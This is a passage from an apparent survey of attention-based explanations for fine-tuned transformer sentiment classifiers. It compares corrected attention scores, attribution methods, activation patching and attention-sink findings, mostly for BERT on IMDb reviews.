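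$$R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_{i'}R_{A_{ji'}}\Big).$$

From there it continues to the queries and keys. In the example, the values of the three words get relevances of 0, −0.25 and +0.30, and their weights get the same. The weights' relevances sum to 0.05, so the score of "film" receives a relevance of −0.03 times the score itself. If that score is positive, "film" gets a small negative relevance for drawing weight away from the other words. CP-LRP omits this part of the calculation. Including it seems right in principle, since removing "film" did raise the logit.

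However, the equal split is flawed because it makes the explanation depend partly on the order of operations, which has no effect on the prediction. For example, You et al. multiply 2, 3 and 4 to get 24 and then divide the 24 back among the three numbers. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the shares of 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any of the three numbers to zero would remove the whole 24.

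They also fine-tuned BERT on IMDb and compared several scores with leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time. In a second test, they removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant, and measured how much higher the model's output stayed in the first case.

| Score | Correlation with leave-one-out | Difference between removal orders |
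|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 3.14 |

*BERT on IMDb; higher is better in both columns.*

Relevance propagation did far better than rollout on both measures. (You et al. write the rollout formula without the residual connection, so they may have tested a weaker version than Abnar and Zuidema's.) But even the best corrected score had a correlation of only 0.26 with leave-one-out scores, so it accounts for about 7% of their variation. The cumulative test is more encouraging because both kinds of relevance propagation beat even leave-one-out, possibly because leave-one-out underrates words in repetitive reviews, where deleting one word rarely changes the prediction much.

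CP-LRP, which follows only the content that the weights pass on, did slightly better than AttnLRP on IMDb. On single sentences from film reviews, its correlation with leave-one-out was more than twice as high (0.52 against 0.22). So also tracing why the weights took their values, as AttnLRP does, did not improve agreement with leave-one-out.

### Changing the classifier instead of the heatmap

Chrysostomou and Aletras take a different approach and change the network. They observe that an attention weight refers to a word in context, and add a number that depends only on the word itself. The average vector becomes

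$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i},$$

where $s_{x_i}$ is a score for the word $x_i$ that is the same in every review. In the simplest version, the network learns one number $u$ for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries of the result. Two other versions learn more detailed scores. "Waste" might get a large score wherever it appears, much as it would in a classifier that only counts words.

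They trained classifiers on IMDb with five encoders, including BERT, and two types of attention. Even with BERT, the attention in question is a single extra layer on top, not the 144 matrices inside. The scaling barely affected accuracy. Their tests then deleted tokens from the input, and these are the average results for IMDb with the simplest version:

| Ranking of tokens | Labels flipped by deleting the top token | Share of tokens deleted before the label flips |
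|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, ordinary network | 6.6% | 0.38 |
| Attention weight, scaled network | 5.0% | 0.31 |
| Weight × gradient, ordinary network | 10.3% | 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient, scaled network | 12.0% | 0.07 |

Scaling the network made plain weights worse at finding the single most important token, probably because a word's influence now depends on both $\alpha$ and $s$, and a heatmap of $\alpha$ shows only one of them. The gradient with respect to $\alpha$ includes $s$, so the product of weight and gradient becomes a better measure of influence. Correcting the weights therefore matters more when the network is scaled.

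The comparison between networks can't by itself show whether labels flip after fewer deletions because the explanation is better or because the scaled network's labels are easier to flip. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that, in most of the cases they tried, scaling also reduced the number of deletions for three methods that don't use attention, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from the network. The method also can't explain a classifier that was already trained without it, only replace it with one whose predictions may be easier to explain.

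### Corrected scores on IMDb

*Contrast-CAT* provides the widest comparison on the two-class IMDb reviews. Its own method scores token $i$ for label $c$ as follows:

$$I_R(x)_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat\alpha_i^{\ell}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_i^{\ell}}\odot\big(A_i^{\ell}-R_i^{\ell}\big)\right)_j .$$

$A_i^\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$ (not an attention matrix), and $\hat\alpha_i^\ell$ is the token's average attention weight in that layer. $R_i^\ell$ is the vector at the same position in a reference text, which the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 for label $c$. Subtracting $R_i^\ell$ is meant to remove whatever the review shares with texts that have the opposite label. The gradient measures how much the remaining difference matters for the label.

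Its deletion test used 2,000 IMDb reviews and removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest-ranked first. These are the areas under the resulting curves, where a higher score means a larger fall in the label's probability:

| Score | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.335 | 0.172 | 0.272 |
| Rollout | 0.339 | 0.231 | 0.274 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.458 | not tested | not tested |
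| CAT (vectors × gradients) | 0.632 | 0.625 | 0.452 |
| AttCAT (the same × attention weights) | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.449 |
| *Contrast-CAT* | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.738 |

Rollout is hardly better than raw attention for BERT and RoBERTa, and only somewhat better for DistilBERT. Scores that use gradients bring the large improvements. Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first gives similar results. In that test, a good method should produce only a small fall. *Contrast-CAT* scored 0.047 for BERT, 0.015 for DistilBERT and 0.053 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.158, 0.121 and 0.157 for raw attention and 0.126, 0.090 and 0.184 for rollout.

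Simply multiplying BERT's attention weights by their gradients did surprisingly badly. It scored 0.075 when the top-ranked tokens went first and 0.709 when the bottom-ranked tokens did. The ranking was almost reversed, so the product clearly contained information about the label but had the wrong sign for this use. A formula that works for the single attention layer of a BiLSTM may not work unchanged in a transformer.

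*Contrast-CAT* has an advantage that makes its lead look larger than it is. For each review, it produces maps with 30 reference texts, deletes the top tokens of each map and keeps only the maps whose deletions lower the prediction most. It then averages them, and the evaluation scores the result with another deletion test. Averaged over four datasets, this selection step raised BERT's score from 0.556 to 0.696, more than half of the total improvement over the basic version. On IMDb, the selection seems to matter less. With a much looser threshold for keeping maps, the score was still 0.684, ahead of AttCAT. (Whether deletion scores measure faithfulness at all is a further dispute.)

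The choice of reference texts also strongly affects the score. For BERT on IMDb, the score was 0.634 with randomly chosen training texts, but 0.124 with texts that had the same label as the review, well below the score for raw attention. The heatmap therefore shows what distinguishes a review from the chosen reference texts, and anyone who displays it should say which texts were used.

*Contrast-CAT* also reports a test that doesn't depend on deletion, which compares the rankings each method produces for the two possible labels. For raw attention and rollout, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 1.00 in all three encoders, because neither score takes the label into account. Their heatmaps therefore can't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other. For *Contrast-CAT*, $\tau$ was below 0.05.

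### Whether a corrected score is still an attention explanation

In a network with one attention layer, the contributions $\alpha c$ still show, in a fairly strong sense, how attention produced the prediction. Each one multiplies an attention weight $\alpha$ by the factor $c$ that the raw weights leave out. These products are part of the network's own arithmetic, and they add up to the logit. This is compatible with both the critics' evidence against raw weights and the defenders' point that the network did compute those weights.

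The connection is looser in BERT. CAT uses only vectors and gradients, and AttCAT multiplies CAT's scores by the attention weights. On IMDb, this multiplication changed the result by +0.012 for BERT, +0.013 for DistilBERT and −0.003 for RoBERTa. The effect was larger in *Contrast-CAT*, where adding attention weights raised the average over four datasets from 0.506 to 0.556. Even so, most of the improvement over raw attention did not come from the attention weights.

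The gradient with respect to a token's vector already reflects how later layers use that vector, including the attention weights they give it. Multiplying by attention again is a rule of thumb that doesn't follow from the network's arithmetic. It may help by reducing noise, but the score would still explain the label without it.

The corrections also do different things. The norm of a weighted value shows how much content a head took from a position, and rollout estimates how attention mixed the positions across layers. Neither measures influence on the label. Effective attention, another correction, removes the part of the weights that can't affect a head's output. Relevance propagation and *Contrast-CAT* do concern the label, but they are attribution methods that use attention as one ingredient. Calling their heatmaps "attention" would suggest that the dark words have large weights, and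 on IMDb the words with large weights are often not the ones whose deletion changes the prediction most.

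## The case for attribution and intervention instead of attention

In the best corrected heatmaps for BERT, most of the improvement came from gradients and the attention weights added little, so there may be little reason to start from attention. Some researchers would replace it with attribution methods. Others think that any score computed without changing the network is only a hypothesis, and that researchers have to change a component to find out what it does.

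### An argument from purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask what people want from an attention heatmap in the first place. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most papers that use attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction.
2. The person who wants to know is usually a developer trying to understand or improve the model, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility.
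3. Researchers designed attribution methods for this purpose, and these methods typically cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output.
4. An attention weight describes only one point in that computation, where the vectors may already mix several words.
5. For this purpose and this user, there is therefore no good reason to prefer attention.

They find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use them instead. Convenience isn't much of an argument for attention either, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

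The argument applies well to IMDb heatmaps. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on typed scores such as "3/10" wants to know which words affected its predictions, and a heatmap that merely looks sensible does not help with that.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, though, because a method can cover the whole computation and still summarise it badly. When You and colleagues tested BERT on IMDb, integrated gradients did worse than attention rollout on both of their measures, although rollout ignores most of the network. The argument gives developers a reason to consider attribution methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the one they pick will beat attention. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, and they accept that one score per word can hardly explain a deep non-linear network in full.

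They still see uses for attention, under the heading "Attention is not not interesting". Researchers can study what attention does inside a network, for instance which heads have distinct functions. Attention may also suit users with other goals. They cite Strout and colleagues, who found that attention trained on human markings helped people finish a task faster. By the same reasoning, a website could use an attention heatmap to help visitors skim long reviews, and it wouldn't matter much whether the highlighted sentences had produced the label.

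### Attribution methods disagree with each other

A developer who gives up attention has to choose a replacement, and the candidates often give different answers. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) compares four of them on the two-class IMDb reviews, for a BiLSTM with attention and for DistilBERT. Two are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit back from the output by its own rules. The others, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are variants based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

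| Methods compared | BiLSTM, $\tau$ | BiLSTM, $r$ | DistilBERT, $\tau$ | DistilBERT, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

*Average agreement on IMDb over five training runs. $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation and $r$ is Pearson's correlation between the scores themselves.*

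In the BiLSTM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed less with each other ($\tau = 0.28$) than attention and gradients did in Jain and Wallace's experiment ($\tau = 0.37$). If a low $\tau$ were enough to disqualify attention, it would cast the same doubt on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

Jukić and colleagues think that $\tau$ exaggerates the disagreement. They imagine two methods that score a seven-word sentence. Both give "great" by far the highest score, but they rank the other six words, whose scores are all tiny, in opposite orders. The methods then agree on the order of 6 pairs of words and disagree on 15, so $\tau$ is −0.43, while $r$ is 0.99. Pearson's $r$ is higher wherever the methods disagree in the table. But for DistilBERT, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have an $r$ of only 0.27, so noise among unimportant words doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

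Jukić and colleagues reason that a trained model has only one true ranking of its input words, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues instead that many of these methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed".

Gradient and gradient times input can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose the logit is $3a+b$, with $a=0.1$ and $b=2$. The gradient ranks $a$ first because the logit is three times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$. Gradient times input ranks $b$ first because $b$ adds 2 to the logit and $a$ adds only 0.3. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different quantities, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity and saliency, respectively.

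The argument from purpose supports attribution methods but doesn't define what it means for a word to matter, so a developer must decide that first. One way to choose a method is to plant a known shortcut in the training data and check which methods find it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test, in which some of the most popular configurations did poorly.

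How well attribution methods agree depends on the network as well as the methods. Jukić and colleagues also trained BiLSTMs with a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. On IMDb, this raised the average $\tau$ between attribution methods from 0.47 to 0.60, and $r$ from 0.72 to 0.80. The conicity penalty of Mohankumar and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.52 but lowered $r$ to 0.64. Mixing context into the hidden states therefore seems to cause problems for attribution methods too, and replacing attention with attribution does not remove them.

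### The argument for intervention

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review studies in which researchers change attention heads and observe the effect. They argue that a heatmap only records what a network did on one input. A head might give "waste" a large weight whenever it appears in a negative review without helping to produce the label. The head matters if changing what it does would change the output, and the direct way to check is to make that change. Kadem and Zheng would still use heatmaps to generate hypotheses, then test them with interventions.

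They make the same complaint about rollout and attribution scores, which take less computation but in their view can't establish causes. This slightly overstates the contrast between attribution and intervention. Leave-one-out is already an intervention, though it changes the text rather than the inside of the network, and a gradient predicts the effect of a very small intervention. The disagreement is over whether to trust such predictions or carry out the change.

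Most of the studies in the review remove whole heads. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head does, including functions unrelated to sentiment, and may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with one the same network produced for another text.

### Activation patching on two short reviews

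*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a 2024 guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, describes the standard procedure. Take the reviews "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", a pair that *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives as an example. They differ in one word and should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. With a BERT classifier and made-up logits, the steps are:

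1. Run the classifier on the "great" review and save the output of every attention head. Say the logit is +4.
2. Run it on the "terrible" review. Say the logit is −4.
3. Run the "terrible" review again, but overwrite the output of one head, such as the fifth head in layer 9, with its saved output from the "great" review. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered vectors.
4. Record the new logit, say −1, and work out how much of the difference has returned:

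$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{terrible}}}{z_{\text{great}}-z_{\text{terrible}}}=\frac{-1-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=0.375 .$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other 143 heads.

In this example, the one head restores 37.5% of the difference. A head that deals only with grammar, or with the fact that the text is about a movie, restores almost nothing because its output is nearly the same for both reviews. This is the main advantage over setting outputs to zero.

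A researcher can also copy in the other direction, from the "terrible" run into the "great" run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying from "great" to "terrible" tests whether a head's output is sufficient to restore the positive prediction, while the reverse tests whether the output is necessary to keep it.

Suppose that only heads A and B matter and that neither feeds the other. Let $Y(S)$ be the logit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, when the heads in $S$ have their "great" outputs and the rest have their "terrible" outputs. The two directions measure

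$$Y(\{A\})-Y(\varnothing)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y(\{A,B\})-Y(\{B\}).$$

If either head alone is enough for a positive prediction, the first number is 1 and the second is 0, and these values are reversed if the prediction needs both heads. An experiment in only one direction could therefore miss A completely. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, call such quantities the pure and total indirect effects, and show that they differ by exactly the interactions between A and the other parts.

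### Copying a head's output or its attention weights

Patching a head's output replaces the whole weighted average of the values, while patching only its attention weights keeps the values computed from the current text.

Suppose a head at [CLS] gives half its weight to the last word of each review, "great" or "terrible", and the other half to words that add nothing to the logit. If the last word got all the weight, "great" would add 4 and "terrible" would subtract 4, so the head adds 2 for the first review and subtracts 2 for the second. Copying the head's output from the "great" run into the "terrible" run changes its contribution from −2 to +2. Copying its weights has no effect, because they are the same in both runs. The two heatmaps would therefore be identical, even though this head carries the evidence that separates the reviews.

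Changing the weights makes more sense when the question is where a head gets its information. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) did this to study attention from a pronoun to earlier words, using sentences in which a nurse examines a farmer and the next clause begins with "she".

Bastings and Filippova report a more radical objection from Grimsley and colleagues, that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping everything else in the network the same. Later layers do respond to the change, but their response is the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Experimenters can hold fixed whatever does not depend on the changed weights, as Jain and Wallace did with the hidden states.

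### Patching in encoder classifiers

Researchers seem to have done little or no activation patching on encoders fine-tuned on IMDb, though they have used it on other encoders. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) copied internal vectors between inputs in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Work that does use IMDb sentences tends to observe the model without intervening on it. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compares a sentence that praises a film's plot and acting with one that criticises them. In layer 12 of the fine-tuned model, the negative sentence produced strong activations and the positive one produced almost none. That layer evidently distinguishes the two sentences, but only copying activations from one sentence's run into the other's would show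 whether the label depends on the difference.

The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether a sentence from a news article is biased. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias. The researchers fine-tuned half of the models in the ordinary way and the rest with an objective that also rewarded last-layer [CLS] attention for matching the experts' markings.

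Chen and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a small set of heads that can produce the prediction by themselves. They replaced the marked words with BERT's mask token, copied each head's output from the original sentence into the masked one, and ranked the heads by the size of the effect. They then restored the top heads together. The table gives the share of the original gap in average predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences that returned when they restored 30 heads.

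| Model | F1 | Agreement of attention with experts | Gap restored by 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.829 / 0.805 | 0.523 / 0.476 | 57% / 57% |
| BERT-large | 0.812 / 0.809 | 0.554 / 0.487 | 92% / 41% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.843 / 0.831 | 0.492 / 0.575 | 29% / 49% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.849 / 0.863 | 0.470 / 0.512 | 7% / 3% |

*Ordinary fine-tuning first, attention-supervised fine-tuning second. Agreement is the chance that a marked word has more attention than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.*

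With ordinary fine-tuning, attention agreed with the experts hardly better than chance. Supervising the attention improved agreement somewhat in RoBERTa but reduced it in BERT, even though the training rewarded agreement. This may be because the experts marked so few words (fewer than two per biased sentence, on average) that a network could come close to the target by giving nearly every word little attention. Multiplying attention by its gradient gave better agreement in all eight models, ranging from 0.54 to 0.69.

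The circuits were large. In the ordinary BERT-base, the best single head restored 18% of the gap, the best ten restored 29%, and the best 30, about a fifth of all its heads, restored 57%. A heatmap of a single head cannot show a computation spread across so many. Agreement with the experts did not predict how much of the gap a small circuit restored, but eight models are too few to say much about this.

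The figure of 92% for BERT-large is misleading. Chen and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the final [CLS] vectors instead of using the models' own output layers. This classifier produced a gap of only 0.016 for BERT-large, compared with 0.306 for BERT-base, so the 30 heads restored most of a very small gap. The fine-tuned BERT-large itself classified sentences well, but this experiment reveals little about how it did so.

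### Comparing attention with interventions in ModernBERT

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured both attention weights and the effects of interventions in the same network. Their model, Laya, is based on ModernBERT-large and answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya scores the option from a marker token placed before it, much as BERT predicts a label from [CLS].

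To find out which part of an option the model used, Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. On a sample of 320 questions, one fine-tuned version followed the name 66.9% of the time. When they blocked all attention from the markers to the names of their own options in layers 14 to 17 of 28 (counting from zero), that share fell to 16.2%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%.

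Patching pointed to the same layers. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. On question types they had not used to choose the layers, this restored 14% of the lead that the correct option had lost after layer 15 and 70% after layer 16. By layer 16, the markers' vectors evidently contained most of the information about the names that the decision depended on.

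A heatmap might have helped identify the layers that mattered, but not the individual heads. Across groups of four layers, the average attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, though this figure is uncertain because there were only 13 groups and they overlapped. Across the 448 single heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of removing that head was 0.01. One head placed 75% of its attention on the names, yet removing any single head changed the share of name-following answers by at most 8.8 percentage points.

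The network therefore needed attention to move information, but a given head's weights were useless for judging that head's importance. The questions were synthetic and the study covers one architecture, so the numbers may differ for film reviews. The researchers' expectations were also a poor guide, since 9 of the 12 predictions that they wrote down before each experiment and could score were wrong, including the prediction that the model would read the names in its first third.

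### Patching sentiment in GPT-2

The most detailed patching results for sentiment concern a different kind of model, GPT-2, which is a decoder that predicts each word of a text from the words before it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) patched GPT-2's 12 layers one at a time. Hatua did not fine-tune the model for sentiment. The labels came from a linear classifier trained on its final layer, which had an accuracy of 95%.

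Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its largest effects in layers 0 to 3, mainly at the position of the word itself, and these effects varied little between sentences. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect the polarity of single words. A second set of 8,000 pairs changed the context, for example by adding "not" or turning praise into sarcasm. Hatua had expected the middle layers to handle this, but layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

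The increase towards the last layers may partly come from the method. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation copied from a late layer already includes the results of earlier layers. A large effect in layer 11 could mean that this layer combines "not" with "good", or only that an earlier layer combined them and the result is still present in layer 11.

It is also unclear whether BERT divides the work in the same way. In a sentence like "good it was not", GPT-2's vector at "good" can't contain anything about the "not" that follows, whereas BERT can combine the two words from its first layer on. The study patched whole layers, so it doesn't show which attention heads were involved in either model.

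### Where patching can mislead

A patching result applies to the difference between two particular texts. Swapping "great" for "terrible" can reveal heads that carry the polarity of that word, but not heads that separate the reviewer's verdict from the plot, since those do the same thing in both runs. In a long IMDb review with several verdicts, swapping one word may also hardly change the logit, which leaves little difference to trace. Researchers would have to change several words at once or use short texts, which may not engage the same heads.

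Heads also affect each other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which compensate when another head fails. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. Other heads consistently push the output away from the correct answer. A circuit that contains half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can appear to restore the whole prediction. Kadem and Zheng add that one head may do several unrelated jobs, in which case an intervention shows that the head matters but not which job it matters for.

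The choice of measure can also change the results, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) investigates for decoders. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because probabilities barely move when a model is already confident. But logits have a weakness that is serious with two labels. In the example with "great" and "terrible", a patch that damaged the network and left it undecided would move the logit from −4 to 0. Under the formula, this would count as restoring half of the difference. Copying in the head's output from an unrelated text would be a sensible check.

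Cost is a smaller problem for BERT than for large language models. Patching each head of BERT-base once takes 144 runs per pair of texts. Patching each head separately at every position of a full 512-token window takes 73,728. Researchers therefore often use a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta .$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, $a$ is the activation before the patch and $\delta$ is the change the patch would make. The formula is gradient times input, with a difference between two runs in place of the input, and *Contrast-CAT* uses a similar product for its heatmaps. So the form of intervention that takes less compute is itself an attribution method. Like gradient times input, it can be wrong because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

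Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network responding nonlinearly to the patch. They estimate the error as $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, and suggest distrusting any score for which this term is about as large as $\hat\Delta$. They tested language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. BERT-base is at the small end of that range, so a researcher could run the real patches for every head and use attribution patching only for single positions.

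## What attention patterns do show about a fine-tuned encoder

Attention weights are a poor ranking of words by influence, but they are part of the network's calculation, so they must reveal something about it. Suppose a head in BERT gives "waste" 60% of the weight from [CLS] in one review. This shows that the head can bring content from that position to [CLS]. We would need many reviews to find out whether the head generally favours a certain kind of word, and an intervention to find out whether the classifier needs the head to label reviews correctly.

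### What a small weight rules out

Within one head, a small weight is more informative than a large one because it limits how much a position can affect the head's output. If a position has a weight of 0.001, removing it moves the output by only about a thousandth of the difference between that output and the position's value vector. A large weight makes a large effect possible, but it has no effect if the position's value vector is the same as the average of the others.

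Small weights can add up, however. In a full window of 512 tokens, the average weight is about 0.002, and 500 tokens weighted at 0.001 each together receive half of the attention.

A softmax weight is never exactly zero unless the score is minus infinity. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, can produce exact zeros from finite scores. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tests on IMDb whether such zeros make attention easier to interpret. It measures how widely the influence on each hidden state is spread over the input words, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally).

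The average spread of the input words' influence on a hidden state was 0.71 for a BiLSTM with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For a transformer, it was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a review of 179 tokens, about 40 equally influential words would produce a spread of 0.71. An attention weight of zero therefore excludes one hidden state, but the word at that position can still influence the label through dozens of others. Making attention sparser also lowered its correlation with the importance of the input words on IMDb.

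In a deep encoder, a word that gets zero attention weight from one head can affect the prediction in even more ways. Another head in the same layer may give it weight. An earlier layer may have copied its content to a different position, a route that rollout is designed to trace. [CLS] may also have collected the content several layers earlier and kept it through the residual connections.

ModernBERT's sliding-window layers are an example. In the large version, the attention weight from [CLS] to a word at position 300 is exactly zero in every head of layers 25 and 26. But [CLS] can get content from that word in layer 24, which has global attention, and still hold it in layer 26. It can also get that content in layer 27, the last layer, which is global too.

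In Laya, the ModernBERT-based model that scores each answer option at a marker token, the text that the question is about received 24% of the markers' attention in layer 12 and 33% in the last layer. Khan and colleagues blocked all attention from the markers to this text, in every head of all 28 layers, and accuracy stayed at 90.3%. Information about the text presumably reached the markers through other tokens, or in two further layers that Laya adds after ModernBERT, which the researchers did not block. The markers' direct attention to the text in the encoder was therefore unnecessary for this accuracy, and the text still influenced the answers when that attention was zero.

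For BERT on IMDb, the only words that the architecture rules out completely are those beyond the 512-token limit.

### Heads that track grammar

Some attention heads follow recognisable patterns based on token position. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 heads of pretrained BERT-base, before any fine-tuning. They found four heads that put, on average, more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next one.

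To look for grammatical relations, they treated each head as a simple classifier. For every word in a set of newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the highest attention weight and checked whether the two were grammatically related. They compared the results with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance from the original word.

| Relation | Best single head | Fixed-distance rule |
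|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun ("the film") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("film noir") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

These results are impressive for a network that nobody had taught grammar. But they hold only for certain relations, and no single head captures the whole structure of a sentence. A classifier that combined the attention weights of all the heads with information about the words themselves found the right governing word 77% of the time.

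Word position partly explains why some attention heads appear to track grammar. Grammatically related words often stand next to each other in English, so a head that simply tracks neighbouring words can look like one that tracks grammar. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on four tasks, including SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On average, 71% of the heads that favoured grammatically related words also favoured nearby words.

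A clear pattern also doesn't mean that a classifier uses it. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) found two heads in pretrained BERT that linked words with related roles in a described situation, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". After BERT was fine-tuned on seven tasks, including SST-2, disabling these heads did not lower accuracy on any task.

### Why so much attention goes to [SEP]

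In layers 6 to 10 of pretrained BERT, more than half of the attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues used passages of up to 128 tokens, each with two [SEP] tokens, so equal weights would have given [SEP] about 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggested that heads use [SEP] as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when their function doesn't apply. For example, the head for direct objects gives most of its weight to [SEP] when the current word is not a noun. If [SEP] instead gathered information about the whole passage for other heads to collect, it should spread its own weight widely, but they found that more than 90% of its weight went to itself and the other [SEP].

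To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's pretraining loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] were very small. Giving slightly more or less weight to [SEP] therefore hardly changed BERT's predictions of missing words. The test supports the idea, but it covers only small changes in attention and uses a loss unrelated to sentiment.

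Because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head can't give every position a weight of zero. It can still contribute almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a position with a very short value vector. If 95% of the weight goes to a vector of length 0.1 and the rest to vectors of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.145. Kobayashi and colleagues found that large weights on special tokens mostly apply to short vectors, which fits this explanation.

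Attention sinks are tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) found that the top three tokens received about 60% of the attention in BERT and RoBERTa. These tokens tend to be special tokens, punctuation or tokens at the start of the text, and they keep high weights in the middle layers after fine-tuning. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) traced more than 97% of BERT's extreme activation values to [SEP], full stops and commas, and connected those values with attention heads that do nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also explains sinks in BERT as places for surplus attention.

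Recent studies of large language models suggest that attention sinks, which let a head do nothing, are useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from mixing too much. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that models got worse when sinks were removed completely but improved when sinks were moderately weakened. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that sinks regulate the outputs of heads and push individual heads to attend to nearby words.

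Sinks may also carry information. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that a sink token's value varies much less than the values of other tokens, so it can convey little about a particular text. But even a constant value can serve as a signal. *Attention Sinks* (2025) gives a mathematical construction in which [SEP] adds the same tag to every token after it, and the next layer uses the tags to pick out those tokens. For models that process images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that the sink contains global information that affects the output. Nobody has shown that [SEP] carries such information in an IMDb classifier, so a high weight there is probably best read as a sign, but not proof, that a head is mostly idle.

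Heatmaps that leave out [SEP] hide this idleness. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to [SEP], 3% to "waste" and 2% to everything else. If a program drops [SEP] and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, "waste" gets 60% of the displayed attention, and an almost idle head looks like one that concentrates on a sentiment word.

### Five patterns in fine-tuned BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues looked at plots of attention matrices from fine-tuned models and found that the same few shapes kept recurring:

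- Vertical: nearly every token gives its weight to the same few tokens, mostly [CLS] and [SEP].
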